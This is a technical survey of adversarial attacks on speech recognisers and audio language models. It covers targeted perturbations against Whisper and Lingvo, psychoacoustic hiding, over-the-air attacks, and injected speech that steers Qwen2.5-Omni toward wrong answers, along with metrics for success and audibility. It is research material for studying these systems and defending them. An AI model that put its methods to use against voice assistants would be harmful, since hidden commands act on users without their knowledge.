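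Seven steps of PGD didn't reach the target phrases either, although Żelasko and colleagues expected more steps to help. Another attack used up to 100 steps to find the phrase and 25 more to hide the perturbation. It lowered the word error rate against the target to 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2, and a version with different settings reached 4.0% on Espresso.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples can explain why errors are easy to cause in audio, but not why targeted attacks succeed. Carlini and Wagner conclude that it doesn't hold for audio, but in their plot the linear approximation fails only at the distance needed to reach the target sentence. Closer to the clip, the gradient direction is the better one, as the approximation predicts.

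The fast gradient sign method also rarely reached a chosen label on ImageNet, so this failure is not unique to sound. A sentence is harder to produce than a label because many characters must be right at once. If a single step got each of 100 characters right with 95% probability, independently of the others, it would produce the whole sentence only 0.6% of the time.

### Recognisers that write token by token

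Many newer recognisers don't give each frame a letter. In Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, an encoder turns the spectral features of 30 seconds of sound into an internal representation. As *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes, a decoder then generates one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, until it produces an end marker. Each token depends on the sound and the earlier tokens.

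This makes the attacker's loss simpler, because there are no alignments to add up. For a target with tokens t₁ to t_L, the loss is

− log P(t₁ | x + δ) − log P(t₂ | t₁, x + δ) − … − log P(t_L | t₁ … t_L₋₁, x + δ)

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, summed over the tokens. If a target sentence has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its loss is about 1.02.

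In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used this loss to attack Lingvo, a recogniser of this kind. They took repeated sign steps and gradually lowered the limit on the perturbation, as in the 2018 attack, then made the perturbation harder to hear. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered clips as the exact target sentence, whereas it got the whole sentence right on only 58.6% of the unaltered clips. They chose targets about as long as the original sentences because they considered it unrealistic to turn ten words into twenty.

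#### Are they harder to attack than CTC recognisers?

Olivier and Raj compared perturbations on 100 LibriSpeech clips using the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio compares the average power of the recording with that of the perturbation, so a higher figure means a quieter perturbation.

| Recogniser | Target reached | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Recurrent, token by token | 66% | 14 dB |
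| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| Transformer, token by token | 100% | 37 dB |

In each pair, the two recognisers share an encoder, so few other differences affect the comparison. Olivier and Raj suspect that the decoder's extra layers make the gradients less useful without making the recogniser truly more robust. The perfect success rate on the token-by-token transformer supports that view. *Hear No Evil* (2022) also found CTC more vulnerable when both output types shared an encoder. It suggests that networks trained with CTC concentrate probability in sharp peaks, which would let an attacker produce overconfident predictions.

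Training details can also make a recogniser look more robust than it is. Seven steps of PGD did less damage to Espresso than a single step, producing a word error rate of 22.6% rather than 65.3%. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained Espresso without label smoothing, a technique that discourages very confident predictions, the rate under PGD rose to 58.6%.

#### Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, and it copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this robustness also protects it from attack. On the largest model, random noise with as much power as the speech raised the word error rate from 1.6% to 32.6%. An untargeted PGD perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the speech's power raised it to 34.1%. Smaller models did worse, with error rates up to 96.1% at the same perturbation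 size.

The targeted attacks used the cross-entropy loss and a shrinking limit. The standard version worked poorly, mainly because the first token was hard to change. This is probably because the decoder uses earlier tokens to predict later ones. After "OK Google", a command is a likely continuation, but there is no earlier text to make the first token likely. Giving the first token twice the weight of the others helped. The attack took up to 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes per clip on the medium-sized model.

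The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and the table shows how many of 17 clips produced exactly that:

| Model size | English-only models | Multilingual models |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 (41.3 dB) | 14 (36.6 dB) |
| Base | 17 (38.7 dB) | 13 (35.1 dB) |
| Small | 14 (40.0 dB) | 9 (32.0 dB) |
| Medium | 13 (40.5 dB) | 11 (29.5 dB) |
| Large | none released | 14 (26.6 dB) |

Seventeen clips and one target are too few to rank individual models. But across the four model sizes that come in both English-only and multilingual versions, the attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only models and 47 of 68 on the multilingual ones, which also needed louder perturbations. The multilingual models therefore seem harder to attack. Olivier and Raj say they counted only perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the averages for the two largest multilingual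 models are below that, so those models' results must include louder perturbations.

### Shortcuts through the decoder

Some attacks are also easier against token-by-token recognisers. To make DeepSpeech return an empty transcript, an attack has to change the output in every frame that contains speech, but Whisper stops as soon as it writes its end marker. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a single 0.64-second sound that acts like this marker. Played before a recording, the sound produced an empty transcript for more than 97% of new clips and worked across eight Whisper models.

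*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) tested whether one four-second perturbation could make many different recordings transcribe as a short fixed target. On a token-by-token recogniser, it produced "thank you" or an empty transcript almost every time. The decoder uses attention, which sets how much each token depends on each part of the sound, and the perturbation drew all of the attention to the start of the clip. On a CTC recogniser, the same approach produced an empty transcript less than 6% of the time and never produced "thank you". Speech that continued after the perturbation ended was still transcribed.

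Multilingual Whisper models detect the language before they transcribe, so the attacker again has a fixed list of labels to target. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 steps of PGD and a very quiet perturbation (45 dB) to make the medium-sized model detect the wrong language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the word error rate rose above 100%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. The transcripts were mostly a meaningless mixture of the two languages.

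Language models that accept sound also have a separable encoder. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* describes a 2025 attack that disrupted transcription by one such model, Qwen2-Audio, by pushing the encoder's output away from its normal values. The attack is faster because it doesn't have to compute gradients through the much larger language model, but it doesn't aim for a particular sentence.

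### Predicting what the speaker will say next

All the attacks tailored to one clip need the complete recording first, so they come too late for live speech. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by predicting what the speaker will say. Their system transcribes the first few seconds and has a language model, Llama 3 8B, predict the next words. A trained network then uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to create a perturbation for the next three seconds. The attack is untargeted and mainly attacks wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser.

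At best, the attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, using perturbations with a hundredth of the speech's power. The same network without any text reached 15.2%. The 35.6% result assumes instant computation, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average. With a half-second delay, the average error rate was 19.2% with text and 17.1% without. With a one-second delay, it was 17.0% with text and 14.2% without. In practice, the language model therefore adds closer to two or three percentage points than to twenty.

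The attack's success doesn't seem to come from predicting words correctly. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming speech, the best result fell from 35.6% to 23.5%. Their system also beat PGD, even though PGD had access to the whole recording. But PGD reached only 17.0% in that test, so it was probably far from the strongest possible attack.

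The perturbations, which Xie and colleagues had trained on other recognisers, failed to transfer to Whisper and had almost no effect on it. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use context to correct a damaged stretch of sound, and that its encoder still has clean speech on both sides. But Olivier and Raj, who used Whisper's own gradients, caused far more errors with much quieter perturbations.

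## How are success and audibility measured for speech?

An attack on a speech recogniser has to change the transcript without alerting a listener, and each goal needs its own measure. Transcripts are fairly easy to score if it's clear which text they should match. Audibility is harder to measure because the usual decibel figures measure only a perturbation's loudness, and people can hear a faint perturbation in a pause yet miss a louder one under speech. With the best perturbations so far, an attacked clip rarely sounds noisy on its own, but many listeners can tell it from the original when they hear both.

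### Scoring a transcript

The strictest test is exact match, which Carlini and Wagner used in 2018 and which allows no misspellings or extra characters. Partial success is harder to score. Ordinary accuracy is difficult to compute, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, because the transcript and the correct text may differ in length. Researchers mostly use the word error rate instead:

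(S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N counts the words in the reference, the text that the transcript should match. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters, including spaces. Suppose the reference is "open the door", which has 3 words and 13 characters:

| Transcript | Exact match | Word error rate | Character error rate |
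|---|---|---|---|
| open the dor | no | 1/3 = 33% | 1/13 = 8% |
| close the door | no | 1/3 = 33% | 4/13 = 31% |
| please could you open the door now | no | 4/3 = 133% | 21/13 = 162% |

A misspelling and a reversed command have the same word error rate. The longest transcript keeps the whole command, but its four inserted words push the rate above 100% because N includes only the words in the reference. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) reports an average rate of 138% for one version of a targeted attack. When the attack fails, the recogniser may transcribe what the speaker said, which can be much longer than the target.

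For an untargeted attack, the error rate is measured against what the speaker said, so a high rate means success. For a targeted attack, it is measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means success. Houdini's 96% and the 0% that Qin and colleagues reached on Lingvo therefore both describe strong attacks. Measuring against only one of the two texts can mislead. In tests by Żelasko and colleagues, a single gradient step made the recognizer get most of the spoken words wrong, but the transcripts matched almost none of the target phrase.

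Even with the right reference, a higher error rate may not help the attacker much. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* gives the example of "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" becoming "I am taking a walk in Central Park". The meaning is the same, but one substitution and one insertion in seven words give a word error rate of 29%.

Some researchers therefore set a minimum error rate. *DUAP* (2026), an attack on voice control systems, counts an untargeted attack as successful only if the character error rate is at least 50%. This threshold excludes most misspellings, but it doesn't measure meaning. If someone says "open the door", transcribing it as "close the door" counts as a failed attack, while "please could you open the door now" counts as a success.

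Exact match avoids these problems for targeted attacks, but it is strict. Lingvo had a word error rate of only 4.47% on ordinary recordings, but made at least one mistake in 41% of the sentences.

The error rate also depends on how it is averaged across clips. Xie and colleagues report 35.6% for their attack on live speech when they pool the errors from all clips, but 49.6% when they average the rates of the individual clips. Suppose a recogniser gets both words of one clip wrong and 3 of 18 words in another. The pooled rate is 5/20, or 25%, while the average of the two rates is 58%. Averaging the rates gives short clips more weight, and these clips probably had higher error rates in Xie and colleagues' attack because a three-second perturbation covers a larger part of them.

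### What the decibel figures mean

Written out, relative loudness is the perturbation's peak level minus the clip's:

20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average relative loudness of −31 dB with the CTC loss. At that level, the perturbation's peak is 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8%, of the clip's peak. At their later average of −38 dB, it is about 1.3%.

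Those percentages are relative to the clip's own peak, so they aren't directly comparable to the similar-looking image budget of 8/255, which is 3.1% of a pixel's full range. Few recordings use the full range. If a clip peaks at 10,000 levels, a perturbation at −31 dB peaks at about 280, which is 0.4% of the 65,536 levels available.

People also seem to notice smaller changes in sound than in pictures, at least as a share of the range. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, describes an ℓ∞ perturbation of 500 levels as "fairly perceptible". That is 0.8% of the range, about a quarter of the change allowed for a pixel under an 8/255 limit.

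The signal-to-noise ratio compares power instead of peaks:

10 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²)

This ratio is higher for quieter perturbations, unlike relative loudness. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's power, or a tenth of its typical amplitude. Xie and colleagues prefer this ratio to an ℓ∞ limit because the ear responds to energy more than to the size of any single audio sample.

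### Noise in the pauses

Both measures give one figure for the whole clip, which can hide what happens in its quiet parts. Suppose a clip contains one second of speech, with a peak of 10,000 levels and a typical amplitude of 2,000, and one second of near silence with a typical amplitude of 20. The perturbation is a steady hiss with a peak of 300 and a typical amplitude of 100.

The hiss has a relative loudness of −30.5 dB, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 23 dB. Both are respectable compared with published attacks. During the speech, the hiss has 1/400 of the speech's power, but in the pause it has 25 times the background's power, so a listener would probably hear it there.

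Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, looked for this problem in perturbed spoken commands. Earlier work had treated a relative loudness below −32 dB as acceptable. For nearly all commands, about 90% or more of the perturbed clips passed this test. Vadillo and Santana then measured the average level instead of the peak, separately for the voice and the background. Most clips failed in the background, and in about half of them the perturbation there was above −20 dB.

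They also ran an ABX test with 18 listeners, who heard the original and the perturbed clip, then one of the two again, and had to identify which it was. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet clips, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. Each figure comes from only 36 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the loud clips is 38% to 72%, so some listeners may have heard a difference there too.

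A perturbation of a given size is louder relative to a quiet clip than to a loud one, so relative loudness would also predict part of this pattern. The test is better evidence against the −32 dB cutoff than against the measure itself. The journal version of the study (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) used 36 listeners and again concluded that the conventional measures are unreliable.

One remedy is to compute the signal-to-noise ratio for short segments and average the results, so that loud passages don't dominate. *Dompteur* (2021) uses this segmental ratio but calls it only a rough approximation of what listeners hear.

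### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

None of these measures accounts for auditory masking, in which a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the level at which people can hear another tone near that frequency. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't notice were missing. An attacker can use it to hide a perturbation where the recording will mask it.

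#### Scaling the gradient

Schönherr and colleagues took the hearing thresholds from a model used in MP3 compression. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used recogniser in which a neural network scores speech sounds and a search then finds the most likely words. The attack first finds the timing at which the target sentence best fits the recording. It then changes the waveform by gradient descent, multiplying the gradient at each frequency and moment by factors between 0 and 1. The factors are larger where more noise can be added before it crosses the threshold, so most of the perturbation goes there.

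Keeping the perturbation within the thresholds proved very restrictive, so Schönherr and colleagues added a tolerance λ, the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed them. The table shows their results for speech. Error rates are measured against the target after 500 steps, and "audible excess" is their own estimate of how far the perturbation rises above the thresholds on average.

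| Tolerance λ | Word error rate | Audible excess | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Tightening the tolerance from 20 dB to zero reduced the audible excess, even though the lower signal-to-noise ratio shows that the perturbation became louder. A louder perturbation can therefore be better hidden. The comparison isn't exact, because the signal-to-noise ratios cover only the successful clips.

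Choosing the timing well also helped. With a tolerance of 20 dB, the word error rate was 64.3% when the attack spread the target evenly over the recording.

Despite its average of 138.2%, the strictest setting usually worked when the attack had more time. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps and stopped as soon as the transcript matched the target exactly. Between 91 and 98 of 100 attempts succeeded for each combination of tolerance (0, 20 or 40 dB) and sound (speech or music). These targets were also easier, since none required more than six speech sounds per second.

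#### Penalising what people could hear

Qin and colleagues put masking into the loss itself:

loss = cross-entropy for the target + α · average over k of max( pδ(k) − θ(k), 0 )

For each frequency k in a short stretch of sound, pδ(k) is the perturbation's level and θ(k) is the masking threshold, both in decibels. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 25 and 10 dB, and the perturbation's levels are 35, 30 and 14 dB. The perturbation is below the threshold at the first frequency and exceeds it by 5 and 4 dB at the other two, so the average penalty is (0 + 5 + 4)/3 = 3. Making the perturbation quieter at the first frequency would not reduce the penalty, because the recording already masks it there.

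The attack computes the thresholds from peaks in the recording's spectrum that are loud enough to hear and louder than nearby frequencies. Each peak raises the threshold at those frequencies, and the attack adds these increases to the threshold of hearing in silence.

Minimising this loss from scratch was difficult because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the thresholds and still fool the recogniser. The attack therefore first finds a small perturbation that works, using an ordinary ℓ∞ limit, and then replaces that limit with the penalty. Every 20 steps, it raises α if the transcript matches the target, which puts more weight on hiding the perturbation, and every 50 steps it lowers α if the transcript doesn't match.

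The Lingvo and Kaldi recognisers work too differently for a direct comparison, although this attack's perfect success rate on Lingvo looks better than the results on Kaldi.

Both approaches remain in use. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies hearing thresholds with tolerances from 0 to 40 dB, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adds a masking term to its loss.

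Masking helps the attacker only if the recogniser responds to sounds that people can't hear. *Dompteur* is a version of Kaldi modified to focus on audible sounds. Attacks on it still succeeded, but listening tests suggest that the perturbations had to be audible.

### Noise, words and suspicion

A listener might hear a noise, make out the hidden words, or suspect that someone has tampered with the recording. A test for one of these doesn't show whether the others occur.

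The hidden words are the easiest part of an attack to conceal from listeners. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and attacked clips in a soundproof room. Measured against the original text, the listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the attacked ones, so the perturbations didn't make the speech harder to understand. Measured against the hidden text, the error rate was far above 100%, and the few matching words were common ones such as "is" and "the", which the original sentences also contained. None of the listeners recognised any speech in the perturbation when they heard it alone.

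In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) made the task easier by giving 25 people eight phrases and asking which one each recording contained. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people chose the target, compared with about three expected from guessing.

Noise is harder to hide. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks, with headphones and as many repeats as they wanted:

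| Task | Original clip | Carlini-Wagner attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Masking made a large difference. When people heard a single clip, the gap between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When they had the original for comparison, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the perturbation was not fully inaudible. "Imperceptible" fairly describes the single-clip result but is too strong for the other two.

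Schönherr and colleagues also found that comparing an attacked clip directly with the original exposes the perturbation. Listeners rated attacked speech, music and birdsong clips from 0 to 100 beside the originals. Clips made with the hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without them, but normally lower than the original. Listeners often rated them about as highly as the original for only one of the three birdsong recordings. A victim would rarely have the original to compare, so the single-clip result is more relevant to a real attack.

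Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips in the test. Qin and colleagues repeated the tasks with stronger perturbations, meant to work despite room echoes. Only 6% of listeners heard noise in the original clips, down from 19%, probably because the noisier clips gave them a clearer idea of what to listen for. With masking, 83% heard noise in the perturbed clips, and without it everyone did.

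Few studies directly measure whether listeners find a clip suspicious. Vadillo and Santana came closest, by asking listeners whether any noise sounded artificial or could have come from a cheap microphone or the surroundings. Listeners gave one of the two most natural ratings to 65.5% of the original clips and 33% of the attacked ones, even though they identified the spoken command correctly in almost all clips of both kinds.

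Some researchers no longer try to hide the noise. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), which attacks the component that turns sound into tokens for language models, aims only to keep the recording usable. Its clips had an average quality rating of 3.01. It compares the noise to that of a café or street, and argues that people routinely put up with such noise and that defenders can't easily remove the perturbation even if they notice it. That may be realistic for a phone call, but an audible attack is weaker than an inaudible one.

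An attack may not need a computed perturbation. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, mixed ordinary synthetic speech stating a wrong answer into the audio of videos. Even when most people didn't detect the added speech, the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer on 25.1% of questions, up from 18.3%.

### Can a formula replace listeners?

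Listening tests are slow, so a formula that predicted their results would be useful. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such formulas with 200 volunteers' judgments of 18,000 pairs of music clips. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with people's similarity ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When people instead chose the more similar of two altered clips, the best existing measure reached 0.44, and Liu and colleagues' own network, trained to match altered clips with their originals, reached 0.65.

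These figures probably understate how well the signal-to-noise ratio works for adversarial perturbations. The altered clips included changes in pitch and speed, as well as random noise, but no perturbations computed to fool a recogniser. Slightly speeding up a song changes nearly every value in the waveform, so the ratio is very low even if people find the two versions similar.

Results for attacked speech are more encouraging. PESQ, a standard formula, compares a recording with the original and estimates how people would rate its quality, on a scale up to 4.5. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), 14 people rated 80 clips, most of them attacked, and PESQ scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their ratings of individual clips. The clips ranged from untouched to clearly degraded, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so PESQ may be worse at distinguishing between perturbations that are all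 nearly inaudible.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) shows why one formula isn't enough to measure audibility. Its perturbations had about 1/500 of the speech's power, a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB. The attacked speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of intelligibility but only 3.0 on PESQ, mainly because of a faint hiss between words.

When perturbations are this quiet, the choice of listeners and the size of the test can determine the result. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports an ABX test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers who used high-quality equipment. On average they did not do significantly better than guessing, but their scores varied widely, and the paper notes that a less conservative statistical test might have found a difference. With so few listeners, this is only preliminary evidence that the perturbations were inaudible.

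## Do perturbed recordings still work when played aloud?

Perturbed recordings usually fail when played aloud unless the attacker has prepared them for it. When Carlini and Wagner fed their perturbed clips to DeepSpeech as files, it transcribed every clip as the sentence they had chosen, but the clips stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Later attackers simulated playback and re-recording while computing the perturbation, and some of their recordings worked across a room or even from outside it. These recordings have much louder perturbations and still fail more often than clips fed directly to the recognizer as files.

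### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and a microphone picks up some better than others. Many microphones also filter out everything beyond the range of human hearing, including any part of the perturbation there. The equipment adds electronic noise, and the room adds background noise.

The room also adds echoes. Sound reaches the microphone directly, then again from the walls, ceiling and furniture, each time later and usually weaker. The room's impulse response, h, describes all of this at once. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. For any other sound x, the microphone records the convolution of x with h:

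y(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + h(2) · x(n − 2) + …

Each recorded value is therefore a mixture of the current audio sample and earlier ones. Suppose h is (1, 0, 0.5), meaning the direct sound is followed two samples later by one echo at half strength. If part of the perturbation is (6, −4, −6, 4), the microphone records (6, −4, −3, 2, −3, 2). The third and fourth values are half what the attacker intended, and two more appear where the attacker put nothing.

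Real echoes are longer and harder to predict. Sound travels about 2 centimetres in the time of one audio sample, so moving the microphone slightly changes how the echoes line up. In an ordinary room, echoes can take half a second, or 8,000 audio samples, to fade by 60 dB.

Echoes change the speech and the perturbation in the same way, so they don't make the perturbation quieter relative to the speech. But a perturbation that is only just large enough to work depends on the recording's exact values, while speech remains recognisable when those values change.

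### Why robustness costs loudness

Carlini and Wagner measured part of this added distortion in software. They found that random noise too quiet to affect the transcripts of ordinary recordings could still destroy the hidden sentence. A perturbation needed about 10 dB more distortion to survive such noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB more to survive MP3 compression. Those increases multiply its peak by 3.2 and 5.6. Starting from their average of −31 dB, the peak would rise from 2.8% of the clip's peak to about 9% for noise or 16% for MP3 compression.

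For the noise test they used expectation over transformation, the same averaging over random distortions that helps physical image attacks. For playback in a room, the attacker can write it as

minimise E[ loss( h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t ) ] + c · ‖δ‖²

Here ∗ stands for convolution, t is the target sentence, and E is the average over random impulse responses h and random noise w. The attacker can't average over every room, so the search averages over a sample. Convolution is easy to include in a gradient attack because changing x(m) by one unit changes y(n) by h(n − m).

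Averaging over rooms makes the perturbation louder because it removes the changes that work best in one place and leaves those that work moderately well everywhere. Suppose one unit of change A raises the target's score by 10 in the first room but lowers it by 8 in the second, while one unit of change B raises it by 3 in both. To raise the score by 30, an attacker who knows that the recogniser is in the first room can use about 3 units of A. An attacker who doesn't know the room needs 10 units of B, which is about 10 dB louder.

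The simulated distortions can include human speech as well as echoes and noise. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) mixes random speech into the perturbed music at each step so that the attack still works while people are talking. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) instead uses a neural network trained to imitate the effects of playback.

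### Four experiments with access to the weights

The best-known experiments report very different success rates, partly because they define success differently. The first was *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), followed by Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks in several rooms. The most recent is *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026).

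| Attack | Recogniser | Distance | What the success figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Kaldi | 1.5 m | command words transcribed correctly | 60–96% |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | plays that gave the exact phrase | 100% for selected recordings |
| Imperio | Kaldi | about 3 m in the main test | recordings that gave the exact sentence | at most 5 of 20 |
| 2026 attack | Wav2Vec2 | not reported | plays that gave the exact sentence | at most 4 of 10 |

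#### CommanderSong

Yuan and colleagues hid spoken commands in songs. When they fed the songs to Kaldi as files, it transcribed every command correctly. To prepare for playback, they first recorded the noise their equipment added and included it in the search for a perturbation. This tied the attack to particular devices, so they switched to random noise, which worked to some extent with all three loudspeakers they tried. They didn't simulate echoes, and they tested playback with two commands in one meeting room.

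Their success rate counts words instead of whole commands. One command had ten words, so a score of 90% on it could mean that Kaldi got the whole command right nine times in ten or got one word wrong every time.

The perturbations were also very loud. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB for the files but below 2 dB for the playback versions, in which the perturbation had about 70% of the song's power. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these songs, though many blamed the loudspeaker or a radio, and none could identify a word of the command.

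#### Yakura and Sakuma

Yakura and Sakuma simulated echoes as well, using 615 impulse responses recorded in many different places. They also restricted the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces well and added random noise during the search. They tried to hide three short phrases in two four-second clips, one of a cello and one of a pop song.

For each of the six combinations, the researchers found a recording that produced the exact phrase in ten plays through a loudspeaker and ten more over FM radio. They chose these recordings from the 500 intermediate versions that each search produced, after playing each version ten times. Choosing the best versions exaggerates reliability. If 100 of the versions worked 80% of the time, about one would pass all 20 plays by luck. The selected recordings were probably reliable, but their true success rate is unlikely to be 100%.

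The signal-to-noise ratios of these recordings ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. The song needed a smaller perturbation than the cello for every phrase, probably because the attack could reuse some of the singer's speech sounds. In every case, the perturbation could be quieter if the recording only had to work at least half the time.

Yakura and Sakuma also tested which parts of the simulation mattered, using the phrase "hello world". When they removed either the frequency limit or the random noise, they found no recording that worked when played aloud. Without the impulse responses, which simulate echoes, they found some, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB for the cello and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB for the song, making the perturbation more powerful than the music. Simulating echoes therefore made the perturbation about 14 to 16 dB quieter, so how loud it must be to survive playback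 depends heavily on how well the attacker models the distortion.

#### Imperio

Qin and colleagues had tested their echo-resistant perturbations only in simulated rooms, but *Imperio* tested similar ideas in real ones. Its attack generated random rooms with walls 2 to 15 metres long and different echo times, so the attacker didn't need to know the room in advance. The researchers made 20 recordings for each test and played each one five times, except for a few that were too distorted to play.

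In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, longer echoes made the attack much less effective. With a reverberation time (the time sound takes to fade by 60 dB) of 0.42 seconds, the word error rate against the target sentence was 42.2%, and 5 of the 20 recordings produced the exact sentence. At 0.65 seconds, the error rate was 91.6%, and no recording produced the exact sentence. Simulating about half a second of each echo instead of 32 milliseconds lowered the error rate at 0.65 seconds to 68.7%, and two recordings produced the exact sentence, but this required a louder perturbation.

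The researchers then used the version with longer simulated echoes in three other rooms, with and without a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone:

| Room | Word error rate, clear path | Exact, clear path | Word error rate, blocked path | Exact, blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 40.0% | 2 of 20 | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room | 55.3% | 1 of 20 | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

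In the blocked tests, the loudspeaker was under a table in the first two rooms and outside the open door of the office. Under the tables, it was closer to the microphone than in the clear-path tests, yet the error rates were higher. Still, one recording produced the exact sentence when played from outside the office, even though the microphone received only reflected sound.

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that a generic attack is more likely to succeed than one designed for the target room. The word error rates support this. For speech, the rate was 42.2% with the generic attack and 65.0% with the adapted one. But each attack produced 6 exact matches in 60 recordings across speech, music and birdsong, so the safer conclusion is that knowing the room gave the attacker no clear advantage.

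They also argue that an attacker needs only one recording that works and can choose the most robust from a large batch. A success rate of 2 in 20 is therefore more worrying than it looks, if the attacker can first test the recordings in a similar setting.

#### A newer recogniser

The 2026 attack on Wav2Vec2 used more than 700 simulated rooms at once. It also shifted the recording by random amounts during the search, because an attacker can't control where the recogniser's first frame begins. Wav2Vec2 transcribed the best recording as the exact target sentence in 4 of 10 plays. A version made without the time shifts succeeded once, and one made without the simulated rooms never did. Each setting had only one recording, so these differences are uncertain.

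Adding a masking penalty, which should make the perturbation harder to hear, unexpectedly made the attack more reliable. Without the penalty, the recording never produced the exact sentence, and the word error rate was 44% instead of 9%. This may be because the search with the penalty ran for 11.5 hours instead of one. It increased the penalty only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room, so recordings with a higher penalty had also been optimized for longer. In *Imperio*, hearing thresholds had the opposite effect and raised the word error rate from 42.2% to 70.0% in one comparison. Even with the penalty, people heard the 2026 perturbation as noise.

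### Tests on commercial assistants

Commercial assistants are harder still to attack because attackers don't have the models' weights. *Black box adversarial attacks on commercial speech platforms* (2021) still reports an average success rate of 52% on Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, iFlytek and Amazon Echo. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 9.65 dB, so the perturbation had about a ninth of the original sound's power.

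A perturbed recording that works once may fail the next time it is played. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) retested adversarial songs on a real Echo. With the attack's default settings, only 3% of the songs activated the device, even when played close to it. Larger perturbations worked better until they distorted the sound too much. But songs that had worked before worked again in only 15% of replays on average. A recording that works 15% of the time has an 80% chance of working at least once in ten plays, so a test that allows ten attempts can make it look reliable.

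The direction of the sound also affects how well an attack works. *PhantomSound* (2023) found that an attack on Google Assistant worked less well when played from the side of the phone, probably because the microphone lost too much of the quiet perturbation.

Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out aloud because any distortion during playback can add to the errors. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested perturbations that protect privacy by preventing voice assistants from transcribing speech. The researchers played ten recordings three times each to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, and found that their method protected speech better overall than competing ones. Moving the loudspeaker back to 20 centimetres sometimes improved protection because background noise caused additional mistakes. Such tests should therefore include unperturbed speech played in the same way for comparison.

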